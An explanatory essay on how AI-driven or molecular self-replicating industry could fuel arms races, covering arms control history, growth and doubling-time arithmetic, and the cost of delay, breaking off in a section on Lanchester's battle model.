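# Arms Races Driven by Self-Amplifying Productive Capacity, and Whether Monitoring Can Stabilise Them

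## Arms races, productive capacity and monitoring: the basic ideas

An arms race driven by self-amplifying productive capacity would be a military competition in which states multiply their factories as well as their weapons. Industry has always needed workers, who cannot be manufactured, but robots run by artificial intelligence (AI) might one day do their work. So might molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would assemble products, and copies of themselves, from molecules. A state with either technology could use its factories to build more factories, then turn the enlarged industry to making weapons. Nobody has built such an industry, but writers on security have worried about it since the 1990s. The practical question is whether rivals could monitor one another's industry closely and early enough to keep the competition from ending in war.

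### Stock, rate and capacity

If a state has 1,000 missiles and makes 100 more each year, its stock is 1,000 and its rate of production is 100 a year. If its plants could make 200 a year with a second shift and enough parts, its capacity is 200 a year. More generally, productive capacity means the factories, machines, energy and labour that make goods, as distinct from the goods themselves.

The three quantities can change independently. The state could scrap half its missiles and leave the plants untouched. It could double its rate by adding the second shift, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. It could also build new plants for years without adding a missile. During the Cold War, the rate of nuclear weapons production seems to have stayed well below capacity. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud judged that the United States and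 the Soviet Union could probably have made several times as many weapons without an intolerable burden on their economies, but had no reason to.

Arms control between those two states mostly worked by counting the stock of weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern across successive treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut that to one site. The SALT I agreement of the same year stopped construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, set an initial ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500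 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

START I provided for monitoring at the perimeter of plants that made intercontinental missiles. Monitors at a factory gate learn the rate of production rather than the plant's capacity, and the treaty set no limit on how large the plants could be.

An earlier and more ambitious idea was to control the atomic industry itself, before there were many bombs to count. In 1946 a board of consultants to the US government warned that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy. A United Nations commission argued over where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb and the commission stopped working. Part of the approach survives in the International Atomic Energy Agency's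 inspections, which check what states without nuclear weapons declare about their nuclear material and facilities. Even the counting of stocks has now lapsed between the two largest nuclear powers, whose last treaty, as Mayhew and colleagues note, has expired with nothing to replace it.

Counting stocks was reasonable while capacity changed slowly. If a rival has 1,000 missiles and can make at most 200 a year, a count of its missiles is a fair guide to the threat for some time.

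### Races, crises and breakout

An arms race is a competition in which rival states enlarge or improve their arsenals in response to each other. It can happen even if no one wants a war. In what scholars call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer leave its rival less safe, the rival responds, and both may end up worse off. Gubrud described this dilemma without using the term, arguing that sovereign states that keep separate armed forces within reach of each other already have the makings of an arms race, even where no ill will exists.

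Some arms races are more dangerous than others, and Cold War strategists developed two tests to identify them. The first is arms race stability, the condition in which neither side gains much by suddenly building faster than the other. Suppose the state with 1,000 missiles secretly goes from building 100 a year to its full capacity of 200, and its rival takes six months to notice. By then the state has built 50 extra missiles, or five per cent of its stock. The rival can make that up, so the state gains little from the secret increase. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, defines the term slightly differently, as a situation in which states have incentives to avoid costly cycles of action and reaction that could lead to deployments that make a first strike more tempting. Gubrud's definition, based on what a state would gain by surging ahead, is more useful for questions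 about production because that gain depends on speed.

The second test is crisis stability, which means that neither side would gain much by attacking first in a confrontation. The kind of weapon and its location can matter more here than the number. Chyba gives the example of missiles that carry several warheads each. If they are in silos that an enemy can hit, the enemy has a reason to strike first, since one or two attacking warheads might destroy many. It has no such reason if the same missiles are on submarines it cannot find. Chyba limits crisis stability to whether states would resort to nuclear weapons, including by accident or on false information. Gubrud applies it to any first move, from mobilisation to the seizure of territory. The wider sense suits this subject because much of the new arsenal might be conventional.

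Breakout is a rapid build-up, open or secret, beyond what an agreement allows or a rival expects. A state can prepare for it lawfully. Edward Ifft's article for the Arms Control Association describes the worry that a country could use a legal, peaceful nuclear programme to get into position, then withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and quickly make weapons. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty knowingly left a similar gap. According to Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, the treaty forbids a nuclear explosion but not preparations for one, and clear evidence of preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection. A larger industrial base, which every government wants anyway, would be a very general kind of preparation.

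Ifft also distinguishes monitoring from verification, two words that are often used interchangeably. Monitoring is the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, whether by satellites, inspectors, sensors or records. Verification is the judgement governments make, at the political level, about whether a party is keeping to the obligation. In the bilateral treaties, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the final judgement might need information that nobody could see at one site on one day. So a state can monitor well and still verify badly, or too late. Ifft is also wary of accusations based only on "capability". Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry is capable of making biological weapons, which breaks no rule. Such an industry is usually called dual-use because it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

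### When the rate itself grows

Self-amplifying capacity is productive capacity whose output can be used to build more of the same capacity, so that it grows in proportion to its size or faster. Every economy has this property to some extent, since steel is used to build steelworks, but labour limits the growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that extra factories are of little use today because there would be no workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, and physical output takes decades to double. Wartime mobilisation can raise weapons output much faster, but largely by drawing workers and plant out of civilian production, and the supply of both runs out.

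If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Maximum output would then grow with the industry, at a pace that depends on the industry's doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would have a doubling time of roughly a year.

The missile example shows what this does to an arsenal. Three states start with 1,000 missiles each and plants that can make 200 a year. The first runs its plants flat out and never enlarges them. The second also runs flat out, but its capacity doubles every year. The third has the same doubling capacity and uses all of it to make trucks for five years, then switches to missiles in the sixth. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity capacity jumps at the end of each year.)

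| End of year | Fixed capacity | Doubling capacity | Doubling capacity, trucks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2,200 | 13,600 | 7,400 |

After one year, an observer who counts missiles cannot tell the first two states apart. After two years the gap is 200 missiles, which could be mistaken for an error in the estimate. The third state is more troubling. For five years it has the smallest arsenal of the three and would comply with any treaty that capped missiles at 1,000. It then produces 6,400 missiles a year and passes the first state in about two months.

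That makes the very large assumption that a truck industry can become a missile industry overnight. Still, the example shows why a count of weapons becomes a poor guide once capacity can multiply. The warning sign in years two, three and four was the growth of the plants. Such growth also makes the arms race less stable, because six months of unnoticed production in the sixth year yields 3,200 extra missiles, compared with 50 in the earlier case.

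### Where the idea came from

The first version of this worry concerned machines smaller than a living cell. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described an "assembler" that would build things out of molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the design as a shrunken factory, with conveyor belts carrying parts from machine to machine and arms on the outside for building replicas of itself. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann explains that the assemblers would first copy themselves, multiplying exponentially, and would make the intended goods only after enough generations. The truck-making state likewise expands its capacity before making its products.

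Gubrud brought the idea into strategic theory in a 1997 draft paper for a talk. He applied the two Cold War tests of stability to Drexler's machines and concluded that a confrontation between roughly equal powers would fail both. The paper's scenarios of microscopic combat have held up less well than its observation that a fully automated production system is "by definition potentially self-replicating", even if it uses ordinary bulk manufacturing and copies itself far more slowly than molecular machines would. Advanced AI might therefore lead to much the same dilemma even if assemblers proved unworkable.

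In the 2000s the discussion still mostly concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organisation studying molecular manufacturing, published a list of eleven risks in April 2003. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) quoted the Center's warning that two nations might enter a "disruptive and unstable arms race" and its preferred remedy, an early and closely guarded international programme to develop the technology. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, also listed a fast-moving arms race leading to global war among the dangers.

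Altmann was more reserved, calling the universal assembler a "visionary concept". He focused mostly on nearer military uses, such as miniature robots and small satellites, though he feared arms races in all of them. He mostly proposed limits on products, including a general ban on mobile systems smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. He concluded that preventing misuse would require very intense inspection rights, backed by international criminal law, but only in the long term.

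Around 2010 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong applied the argument to research rather than production. They were concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and technical progress speeds up enormously. They argued that a rival only months behind could then be many technological generations behind, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm it safely despite its nuclear weapons. This race is in quality, whereas Gubrud's was chiefly in quantity, but a small lead grows by a similar mechanism in both. Shulman and Armstrong also expected verification to be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large specialised equipment that reveal a bomb programme.

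Rapid progress in AI revived interest in the subject in 2024. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he expected an intense industrial mobilisation on the way to it. The research group Forethought then used the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid, accelerating growth of physical production that could follow once AI and robots can replace human labour. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise, which was Drexler's starting point. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no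 new technology beyond AI that can do human cognitive work and the robots it would control. He connects the resulting industrial growth directly to military power, which he thinks still rests on industrial capacity.

As of December 2026, no fully self-reproducing industry of either kind exists. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and Binder wrote in August that the factories and machines needed to automate production "do not yet exist". Robots are common. Vision of Humanity reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, and that two Chinese makers of humanoid robots, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 in 2025. But a factory full of robots still depends on people, both in the plant and along its supply chain. For an industry to reproduce itself without them, machines would have to do everything from mining ore and generating power to making the chips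 and motors for new machines. Estimates of how fast such an industry could grow therefore start from the industries that people run today.

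## How productive capacity can multiply itself, and how fast

A group of machines can build a second group like itself if together they can make every part they contain and also do the digging, hauling and assembly. The two groups can then build two more. No single machine in such a self-amplifying industry would need to copy itself. A lathe can cut the shafts and screws for another lathe, but the steel comes from a steelworks, the motor from a motor plant and the controls from a chip factory, and each of those depends on ore, electricity and machines of its own.

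Engineers who plan industries for the Moon call this completeness closure. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes a 1980 design for a self-copying factory weighing 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. Electronics make closure difficult, because a lunar industry that cannot make its own must import them in quantities that double whenever the industry doubles. Likewise, if a country's factories make 98 per cent of what they need, they can still grow only as fast as the outside supply of the other 2 per cent.

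### The arithmetic of growth

The pace depends on how much a unit of capital produces in a year, what share of that output goes into new capacity, and how fast the existing capacity wears out. The growth rate g is

g = (share reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital) − wear

and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The formula assumes that every new machine starts work the moment it leaves the factory.

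Suppose that each $100 of plant turns out $48 of goods a year, and that $8 of plant wears out in the same time.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Half | 16% | 4.3 years |
| One-fifth | 1.6% | 43 years |

Halving the reinvested share more than doubles the doubling time, because the industry has to replace worn-out equipment before it can grow. The bottom row resembles a present-day economy. Once machines can staff the extra plants, a government can change the reinvested share by taxing, rationing or giving orders, though it cannot easily change how much a steelworks produces or how fast it wears out.

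Real robots fit the formula too. The stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, or about 13 per cent of the previous stock, so about 4 per cent must have gone out of service. At 9 per cent growth a year, the stock doubles in eight years. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is ordinary, steady growth. Shipments of service robots for professional use, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are growing faster. They rose 24 per cent in 2025, to almost 250,000, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

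The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from almost nothing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers produced about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives just over 22,000, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research, given in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, support the lower count. They show over 38,000 by the end of September, some 16,000 of them in the third quarter, which leaves about 22,000 for the first half.

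Whichever count is right, few of these machines help build more productive capacity. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Chinese makers have put some humanoids on factory lines, but only on trial. Doubling times can also mislead when the base is so small. The Chinese company PrimeBOT doubled its cumulative output from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in 14 days, or about 360 robots a day, as Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If the plant kept to that rate, the next doubling would take 28 days and the one after that 56, because the plant's capacity would not be growing.

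### The first doublings

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar that is labelled as rough, contains the best-known estimates of how fast a real loop could run. In the first phase, AI directs human workers. The workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI coaches each one in real time and reorganises whole factories around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar expect better workers to double output, better-run firms to triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs to double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

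This would be a one-time jump in output, and tenfold is probably too high an estimate. The best firms may owe part of their lead to having the best workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts that part twice. Better instructions also cannot make a furnace bigger. US mines already run at about 85 per cent of capacity and utilities at about 73 per cent, according to official statistics used in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026), so electricity output could not rise tenfold without new power stations, however well the AI managed the staff.

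Davidson and Hadshar then ask how quickly the stock of robots and other automatic machinery could double once it no longer needed human workers. Their preferred estimate uses data for a whole industry. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since Binder's data put all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion.) Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years, but this assumes that the new factories stand idle. If each new factory starts producing at once, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.48 (annual output per unit of capital), or about 1.4 years, before any allowance for wear.

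Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the figures leave out wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing capital goods. Accounting for these would lengthen the estimate, but robots could shorten it by working through the night, and Davidson and Hadshar think these adjustments roughly cancel. They then suppose that AI management would make the machinery two to four times as productive, which cuts the estimate from two years to a year or less. This boost is the least certain number in the calculation, and without it the estimate stays between one and a half and two years.

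Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under expert direction might do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this payback time considerably, because a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A maker might spread that cost over ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new set of factories within the year. After this and other corrections they again arrive at a year or less, though they write "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

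*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar argument about the return on robots and suggests doubling times of months. It considers this estimate cautious because outside investors would add their money to what the robots earned. But a robot's payback time is a poor guide to the speed of physical growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but finds that the economy around it would take about a year to double, because robots would be a small part of what had to be copied. Most of the rest would be power stations, mines, steelworks and buildings, which pay for themselves much more slowly.

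### Doubling a whole economy

Binder's method amounts to applying the growth formula to 398 industries together. US government tables record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record its equipment and buildings. Each product's yearly output has to supply what other industries use up, replace worn-out equipment, and add to the stock of capital. Binder looks for the highest rate at which every industry can grow in step without any running short. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

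*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if all output is reinvested and factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for the cost of robots and computers, construction delays, poorer ores and a costlier energy supply. If people consume a plausible share of the output, the doubling times lengthen to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Data from other rich countries give similar growth rates. The estimates cover the physical limits on growth but not whether AI will ever replace human workers.

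It also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. The United States has too many shops and offices and too few makers of machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder starts from the actual economy, keeps consumption at or above its present level and calculates the quickest route to the faster-growing mix. He measures progress by energy output, since everything needs energy. If half of output goes to investment and new capacity takes half a year to come into use, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Scrapping surplus buildings for their materials would save a few months at most.

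Without construction delays, output of machinery and metals could double within months, because these sectors start small and the new economy needs so much of what they produce. A country could therefore be some way into an industrial explosion before its total output looked unusual.

### What could slow it down

Construction time slows growth because a factory produces nothing until it opens. If a year passes between making a machine and putting it to work, the 1.4-year doubling time for US manufacturing goes back up to two years. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Binder allows an average delay of six months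 for structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction because materials arrive throughout the job. A year is slower than the best Chinese practice but about half the Western norm.

Funding does not always make an industry grow quickly. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even though the government paid for it.

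Energy is a harder constraint to overcome. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to return the energy used to make it, and only after that can it contribute to growth. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time of its power supply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder estimates this payback time at about 1.6 years for a US electricity industry built on today's solar panels, including the whole supply chain. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about seven months on fossil fuels and about 17 months on solar power. Fossil fuels would therefore allow a faster start, but they would do heavy damage to the climate, and expanding the economy fourfold would use up most of the oil reserves.

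Declining ore grades barely slow growth over the first few doublings of the world's capital, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Copper is the worst case among the major metals. The ore miners dig contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining roughly as much again as in all of history. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the metal sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

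Specialised parts are harder to judge. For humanoid robots the scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that all the reducers the world now makes would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. They expect suppliers to expand, and if demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories throughout, so output could be higher if robots helped to build robots.

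Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* argued with Binder about advanced chips. One thought that chipmaking could become the limit after a few doublings, because it is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could make up for long lead times by spending more. He conceded that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck. This matters because a chip factory is counted in a dollar table as ordinary machinery and construction, even though it needs a machine that only a few firms can build. The estimates are most likely to be wrong about chips, at least for a country that has to import them.

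It may be impossible to automate some tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works better for packing or cleaning than for adjusting a chipmaking machine, which a former bricklayer would need years to learn. Even if an industry stalled after growing tenfold, it would already have changed the military balance.

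Most economists do not expect this. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over ten years. Binder objects that such forecasts assume AI will never do most human work, and that this assumption is a prediction about technology. He is right that the two sides are mostly answering different questions. An economist can accept all of Binder's arithmetic and still think full automation is many decades away.

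Another reader of Binder's first instalment raised a more serious economic objection by asking who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Someone replied that states could have arms races with each other, and that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. The objection has force for consumer goods, but it is weakest for military rivalry.

Sceptics and enthusiasts about robots sometimes disagree more about when rapid growth in robot numbers will start than about how fast it will be. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doubted that current humanoid robots were anywhere near good enough, and expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings. Over 10 to 20 years, that is one doubling every 9 to 18 months,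 which is close to Forethought's figure.

### How much faster it could become

With fixed technology, the growth rate stays constant. It rises if machines become cheaper to make, as they usually do when producers gain experience. This effect, called an experience curve, is expressed as the number of times total production to date must double for the cost to halve. Forethought collected estimates of 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception, at only a fifth of a doubling. The only estimate for robots, one doubling, comes from an investment firm that did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on 1 to 5 doublings.

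If the cost of machinery halves, the same effort builds twice as much and the growth rate doubles. If costs halve with every three doublings of the industry's size, and each doubling initially takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The industry grows 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. If this pattern continued indefinitely, output would become infinite after six years, so something must stop the acceleration.

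The curves may also stop holding well before that. They come from industries that grew over years or decades while research continued, and nobody knows whether producers would learn as much from the same number of doublings in a few months. Davidson and Hadshar add that if a single type of equipment fails to become cheaper, it will hold back the rest.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast machine populations could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. From these examples, they conclude that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The analogy shows that matter can organise itself that quickly, but not that something able to reproduce as fast as a fly could also make complex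 industrial goods such as turbines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* reaches a similar range with a sounder argument. Much of a solar panel's material is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, but an industry that doubled in weeks would not need panels to last that long. Binder sketches a power system that lasts one year, made of very thin panels with storage and cables. Even with 1,000 kilometres of transmission, it would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the factories that make it, construction time and transport delays, he estimates a doubling time of between ten days and a month. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. His figure is also a limit for the power supply alone. Binder accepts that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might double more slowly, so a whole economy could well be slower.

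### Molecular machines

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* considered much shorter times. He supposed that molecular machines could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes, and that a build-up limited only by raw materials and energy might take a day. Drexler described slower production systems, which could double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Growing from one kilogram of machinery to a million tonnes requires 30 doublings, which would take seven and a half hours at Gubrud's speed, about three and a half days at Drexler's, and 30 years at one doubling a year.

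Whether such machines are possible remains unsettled. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found no scientific consensus. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think anyone could reliably predict from them how fast or how accurately such systems would work. Britain's Royal Society said it had "seen no evidence" in the scientific literature that the machines were possible. Drexler has complained that critics attack a universal assembler that could build anything, which he says he never proposed.

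Most of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle, but they had doubts about particular steps. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a narrow range of materials. Richard Jones, also a physicist, could not see how anyone would get from soft machines that are made of biological molecules and work in water to the hard, dry ones in Drexler's designs, though he could not rule it out.

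Even if the machines worked, their energy needs would limit how fast they could multiply. Making a kilogram of most materials from natural sources takes at least a few megajoules and often a few tens. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, a million tonnes of machinery doubling in 15 minutes would draw about 22 terawatts, more than the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now, so growth would have to slow at about that size. Gubrud expected the race to slow once the competitors had used up the available matter and energy. He also thought that early systems would be slower, use more energy, and need specialised raw materials and controlled surroundings such as vats of fluid.

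## How a head start in growth becomes a lead in weapons

A country that starts a few months late falls only slightly behind its rival when industry grows slowly, but if industry doubled in months or weeks, the same delay could leave it with a fraction of the rival's capacity. How much that would matter in a war depends on when each side switches from building factories to building weapons, and on how much outnumbering the enemy helps in battle. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

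### What a delay costs

Suppose two countries start with equal industries and the same doubling time T, but one of them begins to grow later, after a delay D. At time t the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the follower by 2^((t−D)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's capacity ÷ follower's capacity = 2^(D/T)

Once both sides are growing, the ratio between them stays constant, although the absolute gap doubles each time they do. The ratio depends on how long the delay is compared with the doubling time.

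| Doubling time | One week late | One month late | Three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.01 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| One month | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| One week | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 | about 8,000 to 1 |

The last figure is possible only from a small starting point, because if the world's energy use grew 8,000-fold, it would roughly equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

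Gubrud made the same point about self-copying machines in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Each generation of copying by which a country lagged would mean roughly "a two-to-one quantitative disadvantage in force levels". With his fastest machines, which copy themselves in 15 minutes, a country that started an hour late would be behind by 16 to 1.

Starting with a larger industry has the same effect as starting earlier. A country with four times its rival's capacity can begin growing after the rival has doubled twice and still be level. Differences in speed matter more in the long run because their effect accumulates. If two countries start level and one doubles its capacity every 12 months and the other every 15, the faster one leads by 2 to 1 after five years and by 4 to 1 after ten. A country that starts a year late but doubles every 10 months catches a rival that doubles every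 12 after five years of its own growth, and then overtakes it. Gubrud thought it unrealistic to assume that two sides would have exactly matched technology, so the simple formula is best for short periods.

He also doubted that anyone would get far ahead, because the cost of developing molecular manufacturing would rise steeply the earlier a country wanted it. Even an all-out national project might gain only a few years, and countries that could not afford one might not be far behind. But if productive capacity doubled every week, a country that started only a month before another would have 20 times as much capacity.

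### Leads that widen and leads that close

A constant doubling time keeps the ratio fixed. If growth accelerates, the ratio widens. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson illustrates this with the formula for hyperbolic growth,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose country A starts twice as large as country B and is growing at 20 per cent a year, against B's 10 per cent. A is three times B's size after two and a half years, six times after four years, and eleven times after four and a half. The formula breaks down at five years, when A's output becomes infinite.

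The same delay leaves a rival further behind in productive capacity as growth speeds up. In the earlier example, falling machine costs halve the doubling time after every three doublings. A rival on the same path that stayed six months behind would trail by 1.4 to 1 when the leader had doubled three times, 2 to 1 after six doublings and 4 to 1 after nine.

Limits on resources have the opposite effect. Suppose two countries double their capacity every month, one starts three months late, and each has enough energy and materials for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth. The leader has eight times the follower's capacity until the tenth month, when the leader stops growing. The follower then doubles three more times and catches up in the thirteenth month. A lead in weapons would last somewhat longer. If each country makes only weapons once it reaches its limit, the leader has four times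 as many weapons one month after the follower starts making them, but only a third more after nine months.

A head start may therefore give only a temporary advantage, because the side with more energy and material eventually has more capacity, whoever started first. Gubrud expected the rivals to keep competing for matter in the oceans and in space unless they had already agreed how to divide it. Davidson argues that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output when expansion into space began might take 90 per cent of a vastly larger supply. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent could take more than its share.

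### Factories first, weapons later

The states in the earlier missile table enlarged their plants without giving up any missiles. In practice, a government has to choose between plants and weapons, because steel and machine time used to build one cannot also be used to build the other.

Suppose a state wants as many missiles as possible on a known date. Its industry can make P₀ missiles a year, or use the same output to enlarge itself at a growth rate g. If it builds only factories until s years before the date, and only missiles after that, its final stock is

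P₀ × e^(g(H−s)) × s

where H is the number of years from the start to the date. Waiting longer (a smaller s) gives the state larger plants but less time to use them. The stock is greatest when s = 1/g, which is about 1.44 doubling times. That is 17 months before the date if industry doubles every year, about six weeks if it doubles every month, and ten days if it doubles every week.

New capacity that costs as much as one missile can make g missiles a year, so it takes 1/g years to replace the missile the state gave up for it. Building capacity therefore yields more missiles by the date than building missiles directly if more than 1/g years remain, and fewer if less time remains. For the same reason, mixing the two kinds of production gives a smaller final stock than switching all at once.

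Here are three plans for an industry that can make 200 missiles a year at the start, doubles every year if it makes nothing but factories, and has no missiles yet:

| Plan | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles throughout | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Half missiles, half factories | 530 | 870 | 1,340 |
| Factories until 17 months before the end | 0 | 1,040 | 3,400 |

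The state that builds factories first has no missiles for more than three and a half years. Four months after it switches to making missiles, it has more of them than the state that made missiles throughout.

A delay also leaves a state with fewer weapons. If two states follow this plan for the same date and one begins six months late, the earlier state ends up with 3,400 missiles and the later one with 2,400. This is the same ratio of 1.4 to 1 that the delay formula gives for capacity. Existing stocks reduce the relative lead. If each state already had 1,000 missiles, the totals would be 4,400 and 3,400, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

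Wear changes the best date only slightly. In the earlier example of a plant that can grow by 40 per cent a year, the switch comes 2.3 years before the deadline if the state stops replacing worn equipment, instead of 2.5 years under the simple rule. A more serious problem is that governments seldom know when a war will start. A state that follows the plan is at its weakest just before it switches, so a cautious one would build some weapons early. It would also need time to convert its plants. But if technology is improving quickly, weapons built early may be obsolete by the time anyone needs them, which is another reason to wait.

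### What a lead in numbers is worth

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester offered a way to predict how a lead in numbers would affect a battle. In a chapter of *Aircraft in Warfare* dated October 1914, he compared fighting with swords to fighting with guns. A swordsman can usually fight only one opponent at a time, so extra men wait behind the line. With guns, everyone in the larger force can fire on the smaller one at once, so the smaller force comes under heavier fire than it can return.

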